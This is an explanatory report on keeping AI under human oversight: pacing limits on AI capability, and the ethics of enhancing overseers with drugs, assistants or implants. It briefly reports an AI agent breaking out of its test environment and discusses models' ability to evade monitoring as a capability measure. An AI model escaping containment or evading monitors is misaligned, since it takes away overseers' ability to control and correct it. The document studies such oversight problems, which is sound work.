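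Hallsworth warns that people can also have too little to do. Someone who approves an AI's work all day and almost never changes it will stop looking closely. A developer who removes the routine approval requests may therefore need to give the overseer back some of the work itself.

### Limits on AI capability

Employers can change how they use AI, but only its developers or governments can slow its progress. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they should. AI now helps build its successors, and he fears this could make it advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By the pace formula, if the workload doubles every 12 months, a year's delay helps as much as doubling every overseer's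 throughput.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Enhancement would then be a reason to permit more capable AI, and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to exaggerate how much its overseers had improved. If the limits rose as fast as the overseers' abilities, the overseers would be no better able to oversee AI than before.

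The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and

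loss = −(average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but identifies three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

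Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make the number look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Evasion probably matters most to overseers, because a model can become much harder to supervise without getting better at predicting text.

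*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. The three nevertheless favour the limit, even in its simplest form, if a reasonable third party rules on compliance. An imperfect standard would still slow progress, and companies could amend it later. Kaplan's objections, too, are mostly reasons to supplement the limit with other measures.

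### Would a cautious company just fall behind?

The usual objection to slowing down is that a careful company loses customers and investors to a careless one, which then builds the dangerous system anyway. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while after an agent broke out of its test environment in September. The company says the pause had "a real competitive cost".

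Amodei's main reply is that companies should slow down together and let outsiders check that they have. He wants evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits, though it rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. A law would answer much of the objection by binding rivals in the same country, but it would not bind companies abroad, and Amodei accepts that verifying their compliance would be hard.

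He also thinks competition can reward caution. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he writes, those companies become more interested in it. This may well work for practices that are easy to copy. Giving up months of progress is much harder, and OpenAI's account of its own pause suggests that a company notices the lost progress.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down, and a limit that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. The limit may still be a good idea, but the leader's interest in it is a good reason for someone else to set it.

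Even a limit that every company obeys can cause problems later. Larsen and his co-authors point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit kept companies from using them. If the limit then lapsed, or one company broke it, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend, and overseers would face several years' growth in workload almost at once. To prevent this, Larsen and his co-authors propose restricting the build-up of unused methods as well, and lifting any limit gradually.

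## Who should get enhancement

An employer with good shift schedules, trained staff and sensible filters might still want to enhance its overseers, and would have to decide whom to enhance first. Philosophers have long argued over who should have cognitive enhancement, but mostly about students, workers and children. Their objections to enhancement apply only partly to overseers, because how well an overseer works affects the public.

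### The rich may get it first

In *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* (2008), Greely and colleagues argue that competent adults should be free to use enhancing drugs, but they treat fairness as a serious concern. They imagine an exam that only a certain percentage of candidates can pass. Allowing only some candidates to use the drugs would be like letting only some students bring a calculator to a maths test. If the drugs are expensive, they may also become "the province of the rich", who already pay for private tutors.

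Access to enhancement depends on good information and the right connections as well as money. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) explains that regulators approve drugs to treat diseases, so a healthy person who wants one has to find an open-minded doctor.

*Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) describes a worse possibility, in which most people become so much better at communicating and coordinating that they develop a new, very productive kind of work that the unenhanced cannot do. The unenhanced would then be "the newly disabled". US law requires courthouses to have ramps because it is unjust to exclude wheelchair users, even those who live comfortably. By the same reasoning, it would be unjust to exclude the unenhanced from their society's most important work.

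Nothing on sale today produces gains anywhere near large enough for this.

### When everyone has it

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that if enhancement were purely positional, people would spend heavily just to keep up with each other and nobody would gain.

Suppose fifty overseers compete for five senior posts, and each pays $1,000 a year for an enhancement with an effect size of 0.2. If they all gain equally, the same five people get the posts as would have without it, so the $50,000 they spend each year doesn't improve anyone's chance of promotion. But overseers also catch errors, and in the earlier example the share caught would rise from 5.4% to 5.6%. That gain may or may not be worth $50,000 a year, but it doesn't shrink when a colleague gets the same enhancement.

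An overseer who declines enhancement would still be at a disadvantage. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a suggestion that many people would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take drugs to stay alert. People who refuse the drugs might then lose their jobs to those who take them. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this pressure with compulsory literacy, which hardly anyone objects to even though it changes how the brain processes language. The comparison understates the drawbacks of drugs, which can have side effects and wear off, unlike literacy.

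Enhanced people may fall behind too. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as mobile phones. Each group of enhanced people would soon have to compete with a younger group with better enhancements. People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at the peak of their powers relative to others, and Sparrow thinks this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

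Gene editing is the clearest case, because a person can receive it only once, as an embryo. *Yesterday's child* (Sparrow, 2019) describes a scenario in which employers prefer people conceived in 2035 to those conceived in 2030, because the later group has better enhancements. Even people whose parents never used gene editing would come to have outdated genes. Sparrow also worries that people would start to see each generation as a product to improve on, which would make it harder to treat one another as equals.

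Sparrow says the argument requires rapid progress. Stimulants have not improved quickly, and an overseer could switch to a better drug. Implants are more of a problem, because scarring from one operation may rule out a later model. Overseers chosen or edited as embryos would be worst off, because their enhancement would be about 25 years old when they started work. AI assistants improve very quickly, but an employer can replace one without altering the person who uses it.

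### Spillovers, falling prices and subsidies

The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that enhancement often benefits other people. *Allen Buchanan* (Anomaly, 2012), a review of his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), gives the example of a stronger immune system, which also protects the neighbours because the person who has it passes on fewer infections. In *Enhancement and the Ethics of Development*, Buchanan adds that enhancements that make people more productive are the most likely to spread. He concludes that the state may have reason to support them, as it supports education. This argument fits oversight well, because someone who stops an AI agent from deleting a hospital's records protects the patients.

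Buchanan also expects enhancement drugs to help less able people most and to become cheap once their patents expire. Anomaly, who now works for the embryo-screening company Herasight, agrees with some reservations, because the rich could gain a large lead before the drugs reach anyone else if biotechnology advances quickly from an unequal starting point. Sparrow adds that the price of any given feature usually falls, but the price of the latest model stays about the same.

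Both sides can point to current methods. Methylphenidate and modafinil are available as generic drugs, while embryo screening for intelligence can cost up to $50,000. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* suggests looking at how information technology affected different groups before assuming that cheap access would prevent injustice. This is a sensible test because a cheap computer is worth much more to a worker who becomes faster with it than to one who is replaced by it.

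If access stays unequal, a government could ban enhancement or subsidise it. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane argue that a ban would probably push research into countries with looser rules. They add that a ban might block inventions that would have reduced injustice, because the effects of inventions are hard to predict. Bostrom and Sandberg expect a ban to create a black market, and compare subsidies to public libraries and basic education. Greely and colleagues suggest free access for everyone who sits an exam, much as some schools lend all students computers in exam week.

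Subsidies have limits too. Sparrow notes that if enhancements kept improving, the state would have to update everyone's every few years. Glannon (2008) argues that universal access would not reduce social inequality, though he also thinks unequal access is not necessarily unfair. He is right about inequality if everyone gains the same amount, because the gaps between people would not change. A subsidy would narrow those gaps only if people with lower cognitive ability gained more or if it went only to people who could not otherwise pay.

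Cost is much less of a problem for overseers. An employer can pay to enhance fifty people far more easily than a state can pay for millions, and employers already buy overseers' computers and training.

### Choosing by role

Governments help pay for surgeons' training even though it raises surgeons' incomes. Few people who never trained as surgeons consider this unfair, because they may need an operation one day. Greely and colleagues extend the idea to drugs by imagining a very safe one that helps surgeons save more patients. An overseer could claim enhancement on the same grounds, because overseers' mistakes also harm others. Selecting people by wealth instead of role would give enhancement to whoever could pay, whether or not anyone else benefited.

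This argument works only if the public benefits. If a drug improves overseers' scores on an attention test but not their detection of dangerous commands, it benefits only the overseers. The job must also be reasonably open. If employers hire overseers only from expensive universities, giving enhancement to overseers largely means giving it to the wealthy.

Overseers would also benefit personally, through higher pay and status. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a 1995 estimate that one extra IQ point is associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. An effect size of 0.2 is equivalent to 3 IQ points, or about 6% more income for men and 11% more for women. These figures probably overstate how much an enhancement would raise pay, since people with different IQs also differ in schooling and many other ways.

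How much an overseer keeps after leaving the job depends on the method:

| Method | What a former overseer keeps |
|---|---|
| Stimulant drug | Little after a day or two, apart from any dependence |
| AI assistant | Nothing, if the employer owns the account |
| Brain implant | The device, along with its maintenance and medical risks |
| Genetic enhancement | All of it |
| Training | Most of the skill, if they keep practising |

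Enhancement is not unfair just because overseers keep the benefit after they leave the job, since surgeons also keep their skills when they move to private practice. Employers could ask for a few years of service in return, as armed forces do when they pay for a doctor's training. They could also ignore enhanced performance when deciding promotions, so that colleagues who decline enhancement lose less. Drugs and AI assistants need fewer such rules, because access can end with the job. Implants may instead require rules that protect the former overseer, because someone has to maintain or remove the device after the employer stops paying.

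### What the public considers fair

Surveys give some support to choosing by role. In *Public Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, Fitz, Nadler and colleagues (2013) gave people in the US and Canada short stories that differed in one detail and compared their reactions. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014), a review of 40 studies, lists 4,011 respondents. *Bottom Up Ethics* reports that respondents' views of the risks and benefits varied with how much the user's occupation seemed to help others. They also valued hard work and preferred an enhancer that supported a person's effort over one that replaced it.

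*Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement* (Conrad, Humphries and Chatterjee) surveyed 3,727 people in the US in 2017. Participants found enhancement more acceptable at work than in exams or sport. A Penn Medicine news release gives the likely reason: "when the workforce is enhanced, everyone stands to benefit". This is close to Buchanan's argument about spillovers, and suggests that many people think the benefits of enhancement depend less on outdoing others at work than in a contest.

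None of these surveys asked about people who oversee AI. Fitz and Conrad recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so their samples may not represent the public. Schelle and colleagues found that people who don't use enhancement drugs worry more about fairness than those who do. They also cite evidence that both groups overestimate how well the drugs work. People might therefore object less if they knew how small the advantage was, though they might see less reason to allow the drugs.

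Fitz and colleagues' respondents were significantly more willing to approve of enhancement that restores lost ability than of enhancement that raises normal ability. Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of neuroscience on society*, ask whether a healthy person who takes a drug to counteract jet lag or lost sleep is restoring ability or raising it. If the public sees this as restoration, overseers on night shifts have the best claim to enhancement. Stimulants also help them most. But Mihailov and Savulescu cite evidence that naps maintain sleep-deprived people's performance better than modafinil or amphetamine, and an employer can offer naps without rationing them.

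An employer also has to consider trust. *Understanding Public Perspectives in Germany Towards Illegal Stimulant Use for Neurocognitive Enhancement* (Sattler et al., 2026) describes public trust and perceptions of professional integrity as central to the doctor-patient relationship. Trust matters for overseers too, because their approval means little to people who doubt their judgement. An organisation that secretly enhances its staff could therefore lose more than it gains.

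### Ten doses for fifty overseers

Suppose an employer has fifty overseers and ten doses of a drug a day. As in the earlier example, the overseers spot 60% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their abilities follow a bell curve, the best ten spot 74% on average, the middle thirty 60% and the weakest ten 46%. Each overseer sees 20 errors a day, so together they catch 600 of 1,000.

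The employer could give the doses to the best performers, to the weakest or to the winners of a lottery. It could also insist on treating everyone alike, and with only ten doses that means giving them to nobody. The results depend on whom the drug helps. The table shows three possibilities:

- **Equal gains:** everyone spots 4 percentage points more.
- **Strong gain more:** the best ten gain 6 points, the middle thirty 4 and the weakest ten 2.
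- **Reversal:** the weakest ten gain 6 points, the middle thirty gain 1 and the best ten lose 4.

| Rule | Equal gains | Strong gain more | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ten first | +8 errors caught | +12 | −8 |
| Weakest ten first | +8 | +4 | +12 |
| Lottery, on average | +8 | +8 | +2 |
| All or none, with ten doses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All or none, after buying forty more | +40 | +40 | +10 |

When the gains are equal, the first three rules catch the same number of errors, so the employer can choose between them on fairness alone. The all-or-none rule wastes the ten doses unless the employer can buy forty more. In the reversal, giving the drug to the best overseers is worse than giving it to nobody. Giving it to all fifty catches two fewer errors than giving it to the weakest ten, and uses five times as many doses.

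Some evidence suggests that enhancement drugs can help people who perform poorly without them and impair people who perform well. Mihailov and Savulescu cite studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in people whose working memory was poor and impaired it in people whose working memory was good. Modafinil also appears to help people with high IQs less. Bowman and colleagues found a similar reversal on the knapsack puzzles. Chance could explain part of the pattern, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, whatever they take. Still, most of this evidence weighs against an employer giving the drugs to its best people first.

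One good argument for that rule is that employers often give their best overseers the riskiest work. If errors in that work do twice as much harm, a gain of 4 points for the best ten is worth as much as a gain of 8 for the weakest ten. But a loss of 4 points among the best ten also does twice as much damage.

Helping the weakest first has practical problems. An employer would probably use planted errors to identify them. With 20 planted errors per overseer, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points in the scores, slightly more than the real differences between overseers. The ten lowest scorers would really spot about 51% of errors on average, not 46%, and in the reversal the drug would help them catch about 9 extra errors instead of 12. Overseers who wanted the drug could also do badly on purpose. And if training could bring the ten weakest overseers up to the average,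 they would catch 28 more errors, more than twice as many as the drug would add at best.

A lottery seems the best way to start when a drug's effect is uncertain. It gives everyone the same chance and does not require the employer to rank anyone. It also works as an experiment. If the employer draws new names each day and gives the others a placebo, the employer can compare overseers with and without the drug and see after some months whether the weaker or the stronger ones benefit. The employer could then replace the lottery with whichever rule the results supported.

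The same plan would not work for ten brain implants, because colleagues cannot take turns using them. A lottery for implants would permanently change ten people, for better or worse, so the employer would need much better evidence before the draw.

### Whose overseers, when AI affects everyone?

A company may check an AI model in one country and sell it in a hundred. If the company's overseers catch a dangerous fault before release, users in all those countries benefit. That is a reason to enhance these overseers first, wherever they live.

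But overseers find some faults more easily than others. A reviewer in California may not notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, or recommends a treatment that clinics in Tanzania don't have. A stimulant wouldn't give the reviewer knowledge of Swahili or of Tanzanian clinics. Hiring a reviewer in Tanzania would help those users far more than enhancing one in California.

Reviewers there would still need good tools, and their access to the strongest AI models depends on where developers sell them and what local employers can afford. If an assistant cost $200 a month, it would add 4% to the cost of a reviewer paid $5,000 a month and 40% for one paid $500. The lower-paid reviewer's employer might buy a weaker assistant, even when the AI under review is just as capable.

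Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, created by treaty between governments, to spread useful inventions faster. If high prices kept an invention from people who badly needed it, the institute would first warn the company privately, then publicly. As a last resort, it could authorise countries to let other firms make the product for perhaps one to ten years, and would pay the patent holder a fair price. To act at once, it would need a large majority in an assembly of rich countries, developing countries, charities and companies, including a majority in three of those four groups, so no single group could block a decision.

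Anomaly calls the plan quixotic, partly because it would mainly burden a handful of firms in a few powerful countries. The plan would also suit pills better than AI assistants. A factory with a licence can copy a patented pill, but a patent licence would not give a country an AI assistant's trained model, which the developer may keep secret, or the data centres to run it. An agreement on AI assistants would have to provide access to the running system, perhaps at a lower price for organisations that oversee AI.

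Which countries have access depends on regulation as well as wealth. China already allows the sale of a brain implant for people with paralysis, while Neuralink's is still in trials in the US. Regulators could differ just as much over devices for healthy people.

A government that sees AI as a race may want to keep any enhancement for its own overseers. That makes some sense for military systems, where one side's advantage is the other's loss. But a country also suffers when a rival's overseers miss a fault in an AI system that then spreads across borders. Better oversight abroad helps protect both countries from such accidents, so a country may gain by sharing an enhancement that works.

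## Whether overseers may be required to accept enhancement

Some overseers will not want an enhancement their employer offers, either because of its side effects or on principle. Lawyers and philosophers have asked whether anyone may require workers to accept enhancement, but they have mostly considered surgeons and pilots, whose mistakes, like an overseer's, can harm other people.

### The argument for a duty

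People responsible for others' safety must take reasonable steps to perform well, and what counts as reasonable changes with technology. *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* (Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent, 2014) gives the example of carbolic acid, an early antiseptic. At first, nobody knew how well it worked or whether it harmed the user, and few surgeons could get it, so nobody expected them to use it. Once antiseptics had proved cheap, safe and effective, surgeons could no longer refuse to use them. Taking an enhancement drug might become a duty in the same way if the drug were good enough.

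Unlike an antiseptic, which stays on the skin, a stimulant acts on the brain. Santoni de Sio and his co-authors reply that the law already expects some people to take drugs that act on the brain for the sake of others. People with epilepsy must take their medicine if they want to drive, mainly to protect others on the road. They also cite a 2009 guide from Queensland's health department, which suggested that tired surgeons could take up to 400 mg of caffeine, or five to six cups of coffee. The guide favored caffeine over drugs like modafinil because it was cheaper and easier to get, but those drugs could become just as cheap and available.

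Goold and Maslen (2014), in *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, conclude that English courts are highly unlikely to impose a duty to take enhancing drugs. They consider a surgeon who makes a mistake through tiredness and could have taken modafinil. In their view, the surgeon's responsibility for the patient's care does not extend to taking a drug whose safety and benefit are uncertain. Courts are also reluctant to make anyone risk their own safety solely for another person, and they strongly protect bodily integrity. In *St George's Healthcare NHS Trust v S*, which Goold and Maslen cite, the Court of Appeal held that a hospital had acted unlawfully by performing a caesarean on a woman who refused it, even though doctors thought she and the baby might die.

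They also read the driving cases differently. A court that holds an unmedicated driver liable usually blames them for driving, not for failing to take their medication. By the same reasoning, a tired surgeon who makes a mistake is at fault for choosing to operate. This reading seems better for overseers too. A reviewer who can no longer concentrate has a duty to stop approving commands and tell someone, which is a much smaller demand than taking a drug.

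Santoni de Sio and his co-authors think this leaves room for a future duty to accept enhancement, because Goold and Maslen's case depends on doubts about current drugs. But only part of that case does, since the argument from bodily integrity would apply even if a drug were completely safe and effective.

### Do present enhancers meet the conditions?

Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent defend only a narrow duty, which would arise under conditions that present enhancers mostly fail.

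| Condition | Present enhancers |
|---|---|
| It reduces serious errors | Not shown for people who check AI |
| It is safe enough for the user | Uncertain, especially over years of use |
| Nothing less invasive works as well | Seldom met. Most overseers can nap, drink coffee or hand over to a colleague |
| There is an emergency | Seldom met. An overseer can often pause the AI |

On safety, they point out that doctors have prescribed methylphenidate to children for decades. But those children have a diagnosis and stand to benefit themselves. A healthy overseer would take the drug mostly for other people's benefit, so the risk would have to be smaller to justify a duty to take it.

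The conditions come closest to being met when a lone overseer is watching an AI agent repair a hospital's live computer system at four in the morning and nobody can safely pause it. Even then, caffeine is the obvious first thing to try. If such nights happen every month, the employer has a staffing problem and can't keep treating them as emergencies.

Brain stimulation fails the first condition because its record is too inconsistent, and implants fail the third because a healthy overseer can use a mouse instead. AI assistants don't enter the body, and employers already tell staff which software to use. But Shi and colleagues found that an assistant can make people worse at catching the AI's errors, so an overseer who wants to form a view before seeing the AI's verdict has a good professional reason to refuse.

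### Orders, job requirements and competition

Consent is valid only if people understand the risks, can refuse without serious penalty and can change their minds later. An employer can undermine consent without ordering anyone to accept enhancement.

A soldier who is ordered to take a drug and faces punishment for refusing has not consented, even after reading every page about its side effects. Consent requires a real right to refuse, preferably protected by a doctor outside the chain of command. The same problem affects research. Enemark notes that military personnel who take part in enhancement experiments may not be free to give or withdraw consent, so even the evidence that an enhancement is safe might come from people who could not refuse.

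A condition of employment leaves people free to work elsewhere, but that freedom is more useful to an applicant than to someone who has done the job for ten years and has a mortgage. Employers should tell applicants about the requirement before they accept the job. Existing staff would need the option of a comparable post without enhancement, and everyone would need to be able to stop the enhancement later without losing their income. The employer should also have to show that the enhancement improves the work. A drug that only raises scores on an attention test would not meet that standard, even if people freely agreed to take it.

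Competition can pressure overseers to take a drug even when nobody requires it. Suppose overseers review 100 items a day, a drug raises this to 105, and four in five of them take it. The average is now 104. If a manager sets the target at the average, every overseer who declines the drug misses it. To keep the choice free, the employer would have to base targets on what unenhanced people can do and keep managers from finding out who takes the drug. Some pressure would remain, because colleagues notice who finishes first.

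### What the armed forces have done

Armed forces have given stimulants to healthy people for more than 80 years. In the Second World War, British forces used amphetamine, sold as Benzedrine, and Germany and Japan used stimulants from the same family. Sources disagree about whether US forces also used them in that war. Cornum, Caldwell and Cornum (1997), in *Stimulant Use in Extended Flight Operations*, write that US troops reportedly had no access to the drugs, but *Sleep deprivation* lists it among the wars in which US personnel took dextroamphetamine in flight.

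The US Air Force's bomber command approved limited use of the drugs in 1960, and its fighter command followed in 1962. Control was sometimes poor. A helicopter pilot told Cornum and her co-authors that in Vietnam the pills were available "like candy". After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force's chief of staff banned them in flight. The 1997 article argues that the ban should be lifted because war is not a sporting event and tired pilots crash. Cornum and her co-authors accept that commanders evidently abused the drugs in the Second World War, and possibly in Vietnam, but they trust regulations and better training to prevent this.

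By 2003 the Air Force was again offering pilots dextroamphetamine. *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003), an Air Force news article, describes doses of 5 or 10 mg as a last resort for fighter and bomber crews. Pilots first had to test how the drug affected them, and then chose for themselves whether to take it on a mission. The Air Force later added modafinil. The flight physician Rocky Jedick lists both drugs as approved for certain Air Force crews, though accounts differ on whether dextroamphetamine still is.

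A US Navy guide for flight surgeons, the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), shows how hard it is to keep such a choice free. It limits the drugs to combat and exceptional circumstances, requires written consent and says use is voluntary. It also describes an F-15 squadron in the Gulf War whose commander ordered all pilots to carry dextroamphetamine on every flight but let them decide whether to take it. The commander also carried the pills but took none in the war zone.

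The squadron's schedule casts doubt on that compromise. On some days its crews flew for 13 or 14 hours, then had six to eight hours off. The squadron had fewer pilots and flew more hours than any other F-15 squadron in the war. Its operations officer thought the schedule could have led to "five to ten accidents", and said the squadron "just had to have" the drugs. The commander denied that he assigned more flying because of the pills, but he also said that squadrons needed more pilots for combat. So although each pilot could refuse the drug, the squadron apparently could not have kept up without it.

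An anonymous survey of fighter pilots after the war found that 57% had used stimulants, with rates ranging from 3% to 96% across units. Longer patrols explain some of that range. It is hard for a pilot to refuse stimulants when 96% of the unit takes them, but the survey can't show how much of the use came from pressure, and fewer than half of the pilots returned it.

Military practice gives employers less support for requiring AI overseers to accept enhancement than it seems to. The Navy guide aims to keep tired pilots at their normal level, and explicitly not to raise rested pilots above it. There is also little evidence that drugs can do the latter. *Cognition enhancement by modafinil* (Kelley, Webb and colleagues, 2012) found only three trials that met standards relevant to the military. Elliott reports that crews of tankers and transport aircraft got no stimulants because commanders could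 add pilots. Most employers of overseers can likewise add staff. The guide recommends that commanders sometimes order pilots to nap, but it lets pilots choose whether to take the pills.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farms

On 17 April 2002, two US F-16 pilots who had taken dextroamphetamine flew over a Canadian live-fire exercise near Kandahar, Afghanistan. One of them, Major Harry Schmidt, reported that someone was firing at them and asked to fire back. An air controller told him to hold fire. Four seconds later Schmidt said he was attacking in self-defence, and 39 seconds after the order he released a 500-pound bomb, according to Fox News' *Pilot who bombed Canadians has pay docked*. The bomb killed four Canadian soldiers and wounded eight.

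The Air Force charged Schmidt and his mission commander, Major William Umbach, with manslaughter and assault. Their lawyers partly blamed the drug, which Schmidt's lawyer said might have impaired his client's judgement. Umbach's lawyer said that the Air Force routinely pressed pilots to take it and grounded those who refused, according to a press report reposted on rave.ca. An Air Force spokeswoman replied that use was voluntary. If Umbach's lawyer was right, taking the pills was in practice a condition of employment, regardless of the consent form's wording.

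No court decided the point. In June 2003, Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson chose not to court-martial either man, as the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots* reports. He reprimanded Umbach for failures of leadership and supported his request to retire. Schmidt demanded a court-martial, then changed his mind. In July 2004 Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. Schmidt is no longer allowed to fly Air Force aircraft, and he lost his appeal that August.

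An Air Force lawyer said that Schmidt's side presented no evidence about the pills at the final hearing. Schmidt also gave other explanations, including that his superiors had not told him about the exercise. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether dextroamphetamine makes people rash. It does show that blame can fall on individuals rather than the institution, because the Air Force supplied the drug and planned the mission, but its formal punishments went to the two pilots.

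### Who is responsible for a missed error?

The philosopher Nicole Vincent asks parents to imagine that their child's operation failed after the surgeon declined to take an enhancing drug. Wouldn't they feel that the surgeon had been negligent? Many probably would, but they would also need to know whether the drug would have made any difference.

Goold and Maslen (2014), in *Obliging Surgeons to Enhance*, think it almost impossible to prove this with present drugs. A rough calculation for overseers supports them. If the drug never makes anyone miss an error they would otherwise have caught, then

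chance that the drug would have prevented a given miss = (detection with drug − detection without) / (1 − detection without)

In the earlier example, methylphenidate might raise a rested overseer's chance of spotting an error from 0.60 to 0.642. Of the errors the overseer missed without the drug, they would have caught about one in ten with it (0.042 / 0.40). If tiredness had cut the chance to 0.45 and a drug restored it to 0.60, they would have caught 27% of the missed errors (0.15 / 0.55). A claimant in a civil case in England normally has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. For a rested overseer, that would require a drug that raised the chance of detection from 0.60 to above 0.80.

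It is therefore hard to justify blaming someone who declines a drug for any particular error. For an employer concerned with thousands of errors, preventing four in every hundred could be well worthwhile. That is a reason to offer the drug or hire another reviewer, but it isn't proof that someone's refusal caused a particular disaster.

At a detection rate of 0.642, enhanced overseers would still miss more than a third of errors, so a miss alone is not evidence of carelessness. Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber ask in *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?* whether professionals who enhance themselves also take on more responsibility. In one respect they might, because someone who takes a drug to work a longer shift has a weaker excuse for dozing off. But if the employer lengthened the shift because the drug was available, the employer should take most of the blame. The same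 should apply if the drug made the overseer too confident to ask for help, unless the overseer knew about this effect and hid it. None of this excuses the developer whose AI made the error.

### Implants and brain data

An overseer can stop taking a pill, but an implant needs either upkeep or surgical removal. When the company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, more than 350 people had one. An employer can also fail, so the money for upkeep and removal should be set aside with a third party before the operation. The overseer should decide whether to keep the device or have it removed, even if the employer paid for it. Without these terms, an overseer who depended on the employer's technicians might stay in a job they wanted to leave.

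Brain data is a separate problem because the employer has a legitimate interest in some of it. A headset that detects fading attention could prevent a missed error, but the same recording might reveal stress or illness, and a manager could use it to decide whom to dismiss. The device could process the signal itself and send out only a suggestion to take a break. The employer could also measure how well someone is checking by planting errors for them to find, without recording their brain.

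### Rules on neurotechnology at work

UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies. It covers devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system, which would include headsets, brain stimulation and implants but apparently not pills.

According to a guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions, under the text governments should ensure that neurotechnology at work is strictly voluntary. Workers should opt in and be able to opt out at any time, and employers should consult them and decide jointly with them before introducing the technology. Employers should not use brain data for purposes the workers have not agreed to, collect it outside working hours or share it outside the business without explicit approval. The same protection covers other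 data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate, so it might well cover software that tracks whether a reviewer is looking at the screen.

Under the Recommendation, countries should also prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. Taken literally, that would rule out performance targets that only enhanced overseers can meet. According to the same guide, neurotechnology at work should promote the workers' own health, well-being, privacy and safety. An employer would have trouble justifying the enhancement of overseers on those grounds, because it is mainly meant to protect other people.

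Binding laws cover only parts of this issue. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban would not stop an employer from using a headset that detects it. EU data protection law still applies, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because they depend on the employer for income.

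In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to require medical examinations of current staff only when job-related and necessary for the business. California and Colorado both passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive, but Colorado's does not protect people in their role as employees. Since 2006, Wisconsin has prohibited anyone from requiring another person to have a microchip implanted. The legislators had identification tags in mind, and whether the law would cover a brain implant is untested.

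None of these laws deals specifically with an employer who wants staff to take a stimulant, but the employer would need a doctor willing to prescribe one to a healthy person who doesn't want it.

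## Power concentrated among the enhanced

Today's drugs and devices are too weak to give their users much power over anyone. A much stronger enhancement would create a new danger, even if overseers took it willingly, because other people might be unable to check the overseers' decisions.

### How the power could build up

Suppose an AI company wants its newest model to redesign how it trains later models. Five enhanced reviewers can follow the model's plan, and nobody else can. Power could gather around them in four steps:

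1. Only enhanced people can follow the AI's work.
2. Everyone else, including the company's directors and the government, has to take their word for whether it is safe.
3. If they make a mistake or lie, nobody outside the group can tell.
4. They choose who is enhanced next, because nobody else can judge the candidates.

Nobody has to intend this. Each step could look sensible at the time, and all five reviewers might be honest.

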